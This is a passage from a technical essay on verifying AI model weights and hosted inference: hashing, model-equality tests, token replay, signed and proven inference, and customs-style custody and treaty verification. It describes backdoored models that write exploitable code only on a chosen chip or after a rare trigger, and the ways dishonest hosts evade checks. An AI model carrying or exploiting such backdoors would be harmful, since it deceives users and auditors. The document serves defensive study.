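Few companies serve customers from a Mac, so an earlier result may matter more to cloud hosts. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) reported in June that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could behave normally on most hardware and misbehave on a platform the attacker chose. The tests covered NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPU chips, and server processors from AWS and Alibaba. In one test, the model wrote code with exploitable flaws only when it ran on the chosen platform.

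Unchanged bytes therefore do not guarantee unchanged behaviour. An auditor who tests a model on one make of chip and records the file's hash has good evidence of how the model behaves on that chip, but weaker evidence of how the same file behaves on other hardware. The compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 on one make of chip accidentally changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

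CertiK advises auditing a model where it will run. For a model that runs on three makes of chip, this could triple the testing, and the auditor may have to repeat some of it after a software update that changes the arithmetic. At a minimum, an audit statement should record the chip, the software version and the precision next to the hash. A customer can then see whether the test applies to the service they are buying.

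### Measuring again while the model runs

Checking the weights more than once would catch some of these changes. Tinfoil (2026) describes a system that builds a hash tree over a 140 GB model in blocks of 4 KB, about 34 million of them. Whenever the machine reads a block from storage, its operating system checks the block against the tree's 32-byte root and rejects it if an attacker has altered it since start-up. The system doesn't recheck blocks once they are in memory.

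To catch changes to the weights in memory, the host has to hash them in place, as Gan and Ghodsi's GPU method does. The verifier then needs a reference hash for each chip's share of the model in its final format, so whoever signs the converted version should sign these hashes too.

The next decision is how often to check. If checks came at fixed times, an attacker could restore the original weights just before each one, so they should be random. If they come every *T* minutes on average and the altered weights stay in place for *t* minutes, the chance of catching the change is

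1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*).

With a check every 10 minutes on average, a change that lasts half an hour has a 95 per cent chance of being detected. A change that lasts one minute, long enough to corrupt the answer to a particular question, has about a 10 per cent chance. More frequent checks improve the odds but take time from paying customers. If each check stopped the model for 10 seconds, checking every 10 minutes would take 1.7 per cent of its time, and checking every minute would take 17 per cent.

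An attacker who controls the server could also report the expected hash without checking the weights. Adding a fresh random number to the hash wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could compute the answer from the clean copy on disk. The check is more trustworthy if it runs inside a protected virtual machine that signs the result, although that again depends on the processor's key staying secret.

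Hashing can verify only data that should stay the same. According to Eclypsium's report, adapters, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and other working data also sit in memory after loading. A host can check the hash of an adapter or a system prompt, but data from users' conversations changes constantly, so there is no correct hash to compare it with.

Some vendors look for suspicious activity instead. Stealthium's sensor traces each program that runs on the GPU back to the Python code that launched it, which could point to the library responsible for a change. Stealthium's method for detecting the changes themselves is still at the research stage. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for backdoors in adapters before a company deploys the model.

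Hashing would not expose the models that Dardini's and CertiK's teams built, because every byte in memory is the one that should be there. To find these models, someone has to test the models' answers at the precision and on the hardware that customers get.

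## Checking from outside which model is being served

A customer of a hosted model usually sees only its answers, not the weight files, the manifest or the machine. The customer is like a customs officer who may scan a container but not open it. A scan is informative only if the officer knows what the declared cargo should look like, and someone testing a hosted model likewise needs something to compare it with.

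A host that cheats is most likely doing it to save money, which it can do by serving a smaller or heavily quantised model, or by using the advertised model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes two tactics that make this hard to detect. A host may mix in answers from the substitute model at random, or it may recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model.

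### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned the problem into a standard statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends each prompt several times to both the host and a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that both draw their answers from the same distribution.

To measure the difference, the tester takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. Let *R* be the average count for two reference answers, *H* the average for two of the host's answers, and *C* the average for one of each. The test statistic is

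*R* + *H* − 2*C*.

If the host runs the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose *R* is 20, *H* is 24 and *C* is 16, so the result is 12. To check whether 12 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give 12 or more, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

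In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints (services that answer requests over a network) offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The test could not identify the cause of the differences, which could have been a watermark or a wrongly set parameter.

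Customers have no copy of a closed model, but they can use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs" this way. These are unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions. A pass would have been weaker evidence, because the test covers only the questions asked.

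### Allowing for honest differences

Two honest hosts can give different answers from the same weights. They may choose different temperatures (how much randomness goes into each choice of token), discourage repetition, or add their own system prompts. A tester who ignores these differences will accuse honest hosts, but allowing for all of them may let dishonest hosts go undetected.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to accept a wide range of settings an honest host might use. With 200 requests, neither test ever caught a host that sent 10 per cent of requests to a substitute model.

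Their own method starts from the idea that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution produces a few odd ones. The tester runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model and computes

*z* = (*S* − *E*)/*D*,

where *S* is how surprising the model finds the answer, *E* is how surprising it would expect an answer of its own to be, and *D* is the standard deviation. The tester then picks the temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. A host fails if it has more than five to eight of these in 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

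Mei and colleagues tried this method on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. It detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7 per cent of the time on long answers, even when the substitute generated a quarter of them. Three endpoints that served 4-bit versions of the Qwen model also passed nearly every audit, partly because the settings counted as honest for Qwen included quantised weights. A customer who has paid for 16-bit weights might exclude them.

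Changing which settings count as honest can also create false alarms. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of audits of short answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar problem with another test. That test flagged a different model 78 per cent of the time and a small change of temperature only 8 per cent, but it also flagged the same model at a different reasoning effort 61 per cent of the time.

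### Replaying an answer

A developer checking its own host can do better than compare averages, because it holds the weights and can repeat the host's calculation.

To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate a score. In a common method, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can recreate it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to check answers:

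1. The host writes an answer using a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass. This often processes tokens three to five times faster than writing them one by one.
3. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have picked and how far the host's token falls short of that token's total.
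4. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest machines.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.4 for "dog", 2.3 for "cat" and −3 for "fish". If the host wrote "dog", the gap is zero. If it wrote "cat", the gap is 0.1, which could easily be a rounding difference. If it wrote "fish", the gap is 5.4, which is probably too large for rounding to explain.

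This suits a developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock, where it cannot inspect the deployed weights. If AWS told it the seeds and exact settings, the developer could buy answers like any other customer and replay them. It would need to use the converted version of the model that AWS runs, because legitimate quantisation also changes answers.

At temperature zero there is no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Two gave results consistent with the advertised model. The other three diverged more, but two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference. A dishonest host could defeat this check by running the advertised model only for requests at temperature zero.

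### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Machines running the same model on the same input don't always get the same numbers, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and gets 100 again when it adds the other 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

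The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the machine is handling. Changing the order can change the rounding and so alter the result very slightly. That can be enough to change which of two closely matched tokens the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a large Qwen model, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

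Replaying the host's own text avoids most of this drift, because the verifier computes each token from the host's preceding tokens. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match exactly. The verifier has to allow for the remaining mismatches, and a dishonest host can try to keep its changes within that allowance.

Large changes are easier to detect. In the tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly. Detecting that the model's cache (its working data on the text so far) was stored in 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Small changes take more tokens to detect because slightly altered models often write the same token as the original more than 95 per cent of the time.

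With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, one honest software package produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. The researchers left that package out of their main honest group. If they had widened the tolerance to include it, the test could have missed the 8-bit cache. Even without that package, the standard version of the test missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 because differences between two types of GPU were enough to mask it.

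### Comparing internal values

A verifier can get more evidence from each token by checking the model's internal values. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the host takes the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte record. The verifier recomputes the values and counts how many differ in rough size from those recorded.

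| What the host did | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38, which sorted every case in their experiments correctly. But a change to only a handful of the 128 values would pass, and they acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation was also small. A later method by Karvonen and colleagues compresses the internal values differently and could identify a 4-bit model from two tokens.

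A host can pass a check of internal values without using the real model to write the answer. It can generate the answer with a smaller model, run the finished text through the real model once, and record the values from that pass. Those values will match, but checking the tokens against a shared seed would expose the substitution.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. The project used untrusted computers to generate answers for training a model, and its verifiers could check the answers up to 100 times faster than the computers produced them. The verifiers could also check a random sample and withhold rewards for bad work, which deters cheating as random customs inspections do.

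### Signed answers from protected hardware

Replaying requires the weights, which a closed model's customers will never have. They could instead ask the host's hardware to vouch for each answer.

Duddu and He describe how this works in a trusted execution environment. The machine hashes the weights when it starts and signs the result. For each request, it then produces

*σ* = Sign(Hash(*instructions*, *input*, *model*, *output*), *n*),

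where *input* and *model* stand for signed records containing the hashes of the customer's data and the weights, and *n* is the customer's fresh random number. The customer checks the signature and compares the weights' hash with the one the developer published. Neither the customer nor the verifier needs to see the weights.

In their tests on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hashing the weights took about a minute at start-up. For one application, the signed reports then added 0.07 to 0.13 per cent to the computing time. Using a key created inside the protected environment and certified once by the hardware cut that to 0.005 per cent or less. The environment itself slows a model by less than 7 per cent, according to earlier benchmarks they cite.

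At the speed measured in those tests, hashing a 2 TB model at start-up would take roughly two hours, so a host would probably want a faster method, such as hashing on GPUs.

Signed answers share the weaknesses of other attestations. A host with an extracted processor key could sign any answer, and malicious code inside the environment could change the weights after the machine hashed them.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

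With cryptographic proofs of inference, the customer no longer has to trust the chip maker. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a hash tree, and proves that those weights produce a given answer to a given prompt.

It may seem odd that anyone could check such a calculation without repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the host claims that multiplying *A* by *B* gives *C*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and checks whether

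*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail the check if the host could not predict *r*. Proof systems extend this kind of random check to the whole model and use the commitment so that the verifier doesn't need the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

Proofs have become much faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed the DeepProve system on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the older zkLLM. Solberg's *Sable* (November 2026) presented a faster system and compared it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

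| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion parameters | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on a CPU |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, on one GPU working in batches |

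These times are still long compared with running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial-style set-up takes to read the same text. A host could reduce the extra computing by proving only a random sample of its answers. If each proof took 50 times as much computing as the answer itself, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 5 per cent to the host's computing.

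Besides the price, both systems require the host to serve a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic instead of the usual kind. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, so the check needs no tolerance, but it can change the model's output. On a standard text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on benchmarks, so the loss of quality may be acceptable.

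Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable's current version suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers a single token. An optional setting covers every token of an answer, but to a looser standard.

Song tries to avoid changing the model by proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary calculation, each with a small allowance for rounding. But this method allows much more cheating. At the default settings, a host could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proofs.

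### What each check needs and notices

| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | Smallest change it should notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The weights or a trusted service | Under $1 and a few GPU-minutes | One answer in ten from another model |
| Replaying tokens | The weights, prompts and seeds | One fast pass per answer | An 8-bit cache, after 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Comparing internal values | The weights, prompts and the host's records | One fast pass per answer | A 4-bit model, after two tokens |
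| Signed answers | The expected hash and the chip maker's certificates | Under 1 per cent, plus up to 7 per cent for protected hardware | One bit, if it had changed before the machine hashed the weights |
| Full proof | The commitment to the weights | 41 to 50 times the computing, for 32 billion parameters | One wrong token |
| Sampled proof | The commitment to the weights | Hundreds of sampled calculations per answer | About half the tokens, at default settings |

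A full proof shows that the committed weights give this answer, whatever machine the host used. If altered weights happened to give the same answer, the host could still produce a valid proof by rerunning the calculation with the committed weights. A signed answer instead identifies the weights the machine loaded, so it could reveal that they were altered even if no answer has changed yet.

### A trigger that testers never type

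This difference matters most for backdoors. Suppose that one request in a million contains a backdoor's trigger. The chance that a tester meets the trigger at least once in 10,000 random requests is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 per cent.

For a 95 per cent chance, the tester would need about three million requests. At the highest rate Mei and colleagues paid, these would cost roughly $2,300, so a determined auditor could afford them, at least for a model of that size.

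Even a tester who hits the trigger still has to notice the bad answer. The test by Mei and colleagues tolerates at least five odd answers in every 200, so one more among three million would not change the result. Someone would have to read the answer, or have software that recognised the particular harm.

One in a million is also a generous assumption, since an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody types by accident. There are about 95 million billion strings of 12 letters, and an attacker who picks one at random can send it whenever they like and be almost certain that no tester ever will.

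If the host altered the weights after delivery, replaying customers' real requests is more likely to reveal the change than inventing test questions. A verifier who replays 1 per cent of all traffic has a 1 per cent chance of picking any particular triggered answer, and about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 100. A harmful answer that the original model would not have written should produce large gaps in the replay. But the verifier needs access to customers' requests, which Bedrock, for example, keeps from model developers.

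A hash of the weights would reveal the alteration without anyone having to find the trigger. Neither replays nor hashes would detect a backdoor present before sealing, because the reference copy has it too. A full proof would confirm that the sealed weights produced the harmful answer, which could at least help investigators afterwards by pointing them to the developer's training process and away from the host.

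## A transit system for weights between parties that do not trust each other

Developers and hosts can already sign manifests, log handovers and keep decryption keys from unapproved machines. Customs transit also depends on rules about who must approve the vehicle, accept another country's seal, pay if the load disappears and formally close the movement. Technology cannot supply such rules, and few exist for model weights.

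### Approved hosts and declared cargo

Before a lorry can carry goods under a TIR seal, an inspector must approve its load compartment. The nearest equivalent for weights is a host whose machines pass remote attestation. But no public authority approves hosts for holding other companies' weights, so each developer has to judge hosts itself. It also has to rely on chips whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

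The comparison holds only until the weights arrive. A load compartment can stay shut for the whole journey, but a host has to decrypt the weights to use them and may run them for years. A host is therefore more like a bonded warehouse, where goods stay under customs control while the duty is unpaid. Approval of a host would have to cover what staff do inside, and someone would have to review that approval whenever the software changed or researchers published a new attack.

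A signed manifest describes its cargo more exactly than most customs declarations do. But a customs declaration also gives the destination, and the offices along the route receive it in advance. A basic manifest only lists files, so a host could use a genuine one to set up a second, unauthorised installation. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest helps by listing the conditions a machine must meet. Developers could also add a destination and a deadline to the manifest, and send a hash of the result to an independent log before the transfer starts. Someone outside the two companies could then notice a transfer with no receipt.

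### Accepting another verifier's word

Georgia protects a Turkish customs seal as if it were its own because both countries have joined the same treaty. Model signing has common file formats, so anyone with the right public key can check a signature, but no comparable agreement requires anyone to accept the judgement behind it. If an American auditor signs a statement that a model passed a safety test, a European regulator or a second cloud provider is free to ignore it and ask for its own test.

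Recognising another auditor's work would be more useful for weights than for freight, because every verifier that insists on its own copy creates another place where the weights could be stolen. It would also be riskier, because one bad auditor could mislead everyone who had agreed to accept its work. Any agreement would therefore need a common standard for the tests and a quick way to stop recognising an auditor.

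### Proving that spare copies are gone

Signed receipts can confirm that weights arrived, as customs records do for goods, but they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy made along the way.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a way to check that a machine holds no weights. The paper is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. An inspector fills the machine's entire memory and storage with random data, which can't be compressed, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that can return every piece has no room left for weights. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a large group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours.

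If an auditor secretly keeps a 2 TB model on a server with 8 TB of storage, a quarter of the random data will be missing, and 20 requests will have a 99.7 per cent chance of finding the gap. Quantising the model from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the copy to 0.5 TB and lower that chance to 72 per cent, but 100 requests would raise it to 99.8 per cent. Spot checks work much better here than against backdoors, because even a quantised copy of a large model takes up a lot of room.

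The auditor could cheat by keeping the missing data on another machine and fetching it when asked. An inspector might notice the delay, since a server reads its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds and another server's in one to two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell a local read from a remote one. Disconnecting the server from the network would be simpler. The test also covers only equipment the inspector knows about, so it would not find a copy on a drive in somebody's bag.

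### Why a guarantee is hard to write

When a lorry-load of cigarettes disappears, customs officers can roughly calculate what to charge from the tax rate and the declared quantity. Weights have no comparable guarantee scheme. A developer and a host can agree on damages in their contract, but they would struggle to choose a figure for the worst losses.

| Loss | Who bears it | How well anyone can price it |
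|---|---|---|
| The host serves a cheaper version of the model | Customers | Well, from the difference in cost |
| Altered files force the host to stop the service | Developer and host | Fairly well, from lost sales and repairs |
| A competitor obtains a copy | Developer | Poorly |
| Criminals or a state use a stolen or altered model to cause harm | People with no part in the transfer | Hardly at all, since the harm has no obvious upper limit |

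A stolen copy is hard to value because the developer still has the model and has lost only its exclusive use. The training cost is a poor guide, since the copy might be worth little to a thief without the hardware to run it, or might cost the developer billions in lost sales. Harm to outsiders is even harder to account for. If someone used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would have no contract with the developer or host under which to claim.

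An insurer could still sell cover up to a limit if it knew the chance of theft. Before expenses and profit, the fair price of a policy is the chance of a claim multiplied by the payout. For a $500 million policy, that is $500,000 a year if the annual chance of theft is 0.1 per cent, and $50 million if it is 10 per cent. Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known, so an insurer would have trouble saying which price is closer to fair.

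The insurer also needs to know when to pay. A customs guarantor becomes liable when goods fail to arrive, but weights that have been copied still arrive on time and match their manifest. The copy might surface years later, when nobody can tell which holder leaked it, because decrypted copies are identical. When it is unclear where an irregularity happened, TIR treats it as having happened where officials found it. Applying that rule to leaked weights would often mean blaming the wrong party.

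Making everyone who held a copy jointly liable would give each of them a reason to watch the others. But it would also drive away auditors, because a firm that earns $1 million for an audit cannot sensibly accept a share of a $500 million claim.

### What a guarantee could deter

Under the deterrence condition, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. These figures are invented for illustration:

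| Cheat | Gain | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor skips the work of deleting its copy | $10,000 | 20% | Over $50,000 |
| A host serves a cheaper model for a year | $2 million | 50% | Over $4 million |
| A host sells one copy of the weights | $100 million | 5% | Over $2 billion |
| A state steals the weights for itself | $1 billion | 5% | Over $20 billion |

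A $50 million guarantee would easily deter the careless auditor and the thrifty host, provided the surety could recover the money from them. Even if detection were certain, it wouldn't deter the host that sells a copy, because the sale brings in twice the amount of the guarantee. A larger guarantee would make little difference to a state, since no surety could collect from it.

More frequent checks would help deter some of these cheats. If a single check had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the cheaper model, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million. Twelve independent checks over the year would raise the chance to 46 per cent and cut the necessary penalty to about $4.4 million. This works because the host has to keep cheating to keep saving money. But a thief needs to copy the weights only once, and repeated checks of the delivered files will not reveal the copying.

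A workable guarantee would therefore cover breaches of custody rules. The contract could set fixed sums for an overdue receipt, an unlogged copy or a refusal to let an inspector in, much as American in-bond carriers owe damages fixed in advance. Inspectors can observe these breaches and insurers can price them. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect hosts and turn away careless ones. Victims of a stolen model would still need most of their compensation from another source, and for very large losses only a government could plausibly provide it.

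### Who could inspect a transfer

Developers and hosts have the most practical control today, because a developer can withhold the key and a host can refuse files that don't match the manifest. But both have a commercial interest in reporting that the transfer went well.

Outside evaluators with staff embedded at a developer would be more independent. They could witness the developer sealing a model and sign the manifest, as witnesses do at ICANN's key ceremonies. But they have no legal power over transfers and see only what their agreement with the developer allows. Because they would work at the developer's site, they also couldn't see what the host does.

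The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence will soon produce another group of auditors. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee. The controls concern what models can do and how they behave, and none of the layers Mascellino describes covers the custody of weights.

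The companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord has no penalties, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. The auditors could examine how Anthropic sends Claude to Amazon Bedrock, if Anthropic asked them to, but Amazon has not promised to let them see it arrive. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings would be a natural place to add rules on custody.

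The European Commission has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand technical access to it, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to protect them, and the infrastructure they run on, against cyberattack. It doesn't require a licence or advance notice for each transfer, so the Commission is more likely to investigate a transfer after something has gone wrong than to inspect one in progress.

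Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. If it thought it had a one in twenty chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €30 million, which would outweigh any smaller saving on security. That would give the developer a strong incentive to spend enough on security, but it would do little to deter a thief, who would not pay the fine.

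Export-control agencies are the only candidates that have recently stopped transfers of frontier weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or re-export its Mythos and Fable models, or to transfer them within a country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The rule covered access as well as files, and applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

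Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department later authorised release to named trusted partners and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This shows that a government can halt weights at its border or inside it. But a licence only specifies who may receive a model, and somebody else would still have to check that the right files arrived and that no copies ended up elsewhere.

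The US government may also have something close to a bonded warehouse. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, under a government framework for reviewing new models, companies would submit a model for up to 30 days to a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who had access and limits on the company's own staff. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't judge how good this custody is, and other countries could hardly recognise a seal without being able to read its rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in an earlier report by Fortune (2026). The June order was also not public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* discussed its legal basis.

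### Evidence that rival states could share

China would not take an American auditor's word about an American data centre, and the United States would not take a Chinese auditor's word about a Chinese one. Cankaya's proposal is for agreements between states in this position. It is mainly meant to check what a rival's data centres compute, but it would also record weights entering and leaving. It works like this:

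1. Engineers fit taps to the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. Each tap hashes the data passing through, in both directions.
2. The hashes go to the foreign verifier. The data centre's owner stores the data and receives a duplicate of everything the tap sends out, to make sure that it contains only hashes.
3. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks to have the data behind them checked.
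4. The owner feeds that data into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
5. Each set checks the data against the hashes and repeats the calculation that supposedly produced it. If all agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and the data stay inside.

The owner has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check, so it can't make only those records accurate.

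With this design, the two governments don't have to trust the same chip. Cankaya thinks such trust is nearly impossible to establish, because researchers have sabotaged chips during manufacture in ways an electron microscope would almost certainly miss. Each side brings chips it trusts and checks the other side's output. The parts that both sides must inspect are much simpler, such as the splitters that duplicate the light in a cable. A basic splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

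An owner might still hide stolen data in parts of the traffic that nobody reads, such as arbitrary numbers in packet headers or the timing between packets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that overwrites those numbers and evens out the timing. The replacements have to be random, and a party that chose them alone could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a secret number, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

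The taps give the verifier a chance of noticing a copy of the weights as it leaves, which hashes and manifests cannot do. Suppose a data centre sends out 200 TB a day and a thief transmits a 2 TB model without declaring it. The stolen data make up 1 per cent of that day's traffic, so 300 random checks that day have a 95 per cent chance of hitting some of it. If the thief spreads the theft over 100 days, the stolen share falls to 0.01 per cent, but the verifier makes 30,000 checks in that time, so the chance is still 95 per cent. These figures assume that a check always recognises data with no honest explanation.

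### Matching hashes between two data centres

In the online discussion of Cankaya's paper, one reader asked whether the system would rule out training a model across several data centres or moving a finished model to another. The reader suggested monitoring every authorised data centre and requiring the hashes leaving one to match the hashes entering another.

Customs authorities discharge a transit movement in a very similar way, by comparing the departure record with the arrival record. If a data centre in Oregon sends 2 TB and no authorised data centre records the same hashes, the verifier knows that some data is unaccounted for and can demand an explanation, without either record revealing the weights.

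The taps at both ends would have to be set up the same way. They hash groups of packets without detecting where one file ends and the next begins, so a different grouping would give different hashes for identical weights. Both taps would also have to receive the data in the same form, either encrypted or unencrypted.

Matching hashes show that the data reached the right place, but not that no copy went elsewhere. A thief could attach a splitter to the cable between the two sites, and both taps would still record the same hashes. Cankaya replied that links between data centres are hard to secure and carry an enormous amount of data. For training spread over several sites, Cankaya suggested checking randomly chosen links instead of recording everything. The weights would still need to be encrypted in transit.

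Another reader pointed out a bigger gap. A government could keep a data centre the verifier has never heard of, and no tap would record what arrived there. Cankaya agreed that this is very important, but left it out of the proposal because it is a more political problem. Verifiers would need some way of tracking where AI chips go.

### A fault or a cheat

A hash mismatch alone doesn't show what caused it. The owner may have cheated, a stray particle may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have a bug. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the verifier is too forgiving, a cheat can blame a malfunction each time they are caught, but if the verifier treats every bug as a treaty violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

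The severity of the problem depends on the rate of false alarms. If a verifier runs 10,000 checks a day and one honest check in 1,000 fails, it gets about 300 false alarms a month. A real violation that month would be one alarm among about 301, and investigators would probably have stopped taking alarms seriously by then. If only one honest check in a million failed, the verifier would get a false alarm about every three months, and a violation would stand out.

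Cankaya proposes testing the system before an agreement starts, to learn what its ordinary faults look like. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. An owner that cannot produce data matching a hash has failed outright. If the data match but the repeated calculation gives a different result, or the computers in the room disagree, the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves open what they would do at each stage.

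A critic in the discussion argued that this leaves out the hardest part, which is that a patient cheat could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms, so the verifier would learn to ignore them. This criticism is strongest where software has to judge what an AI system was used for. It is weaker where a calculation can be checked by repeating it, because *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that the rounding differences between machines can be predicted and reproduced exactly. The critic accepted this for running a model, but not for training one.

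Transfers of weights are the easiest case, because the verifier only has to compare hashes. If two hashes differ, the verifier could first ask the sender to resend that piece, since a random fault is unlikely to recur. If the mismatch persisted, the computers in the isolated room could compare the data stored at both ends. Inspectors would need to visit only if that comparison did not explain the mismatch. An owner that could not produce its stored data would find it hard to blame a random fault, such as a bit flipped by a stray particle.

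Cankaya's approach relies on the same deterrence condition as customs, and on states caring about being caught. It suits an agreement with many small opportunities to cheat, because one discovery exposes the cheat. It works less well against the theft of weights, since a state may decide that a single copy is worth a diplomatic scandal.

### New hardware or guards at the door

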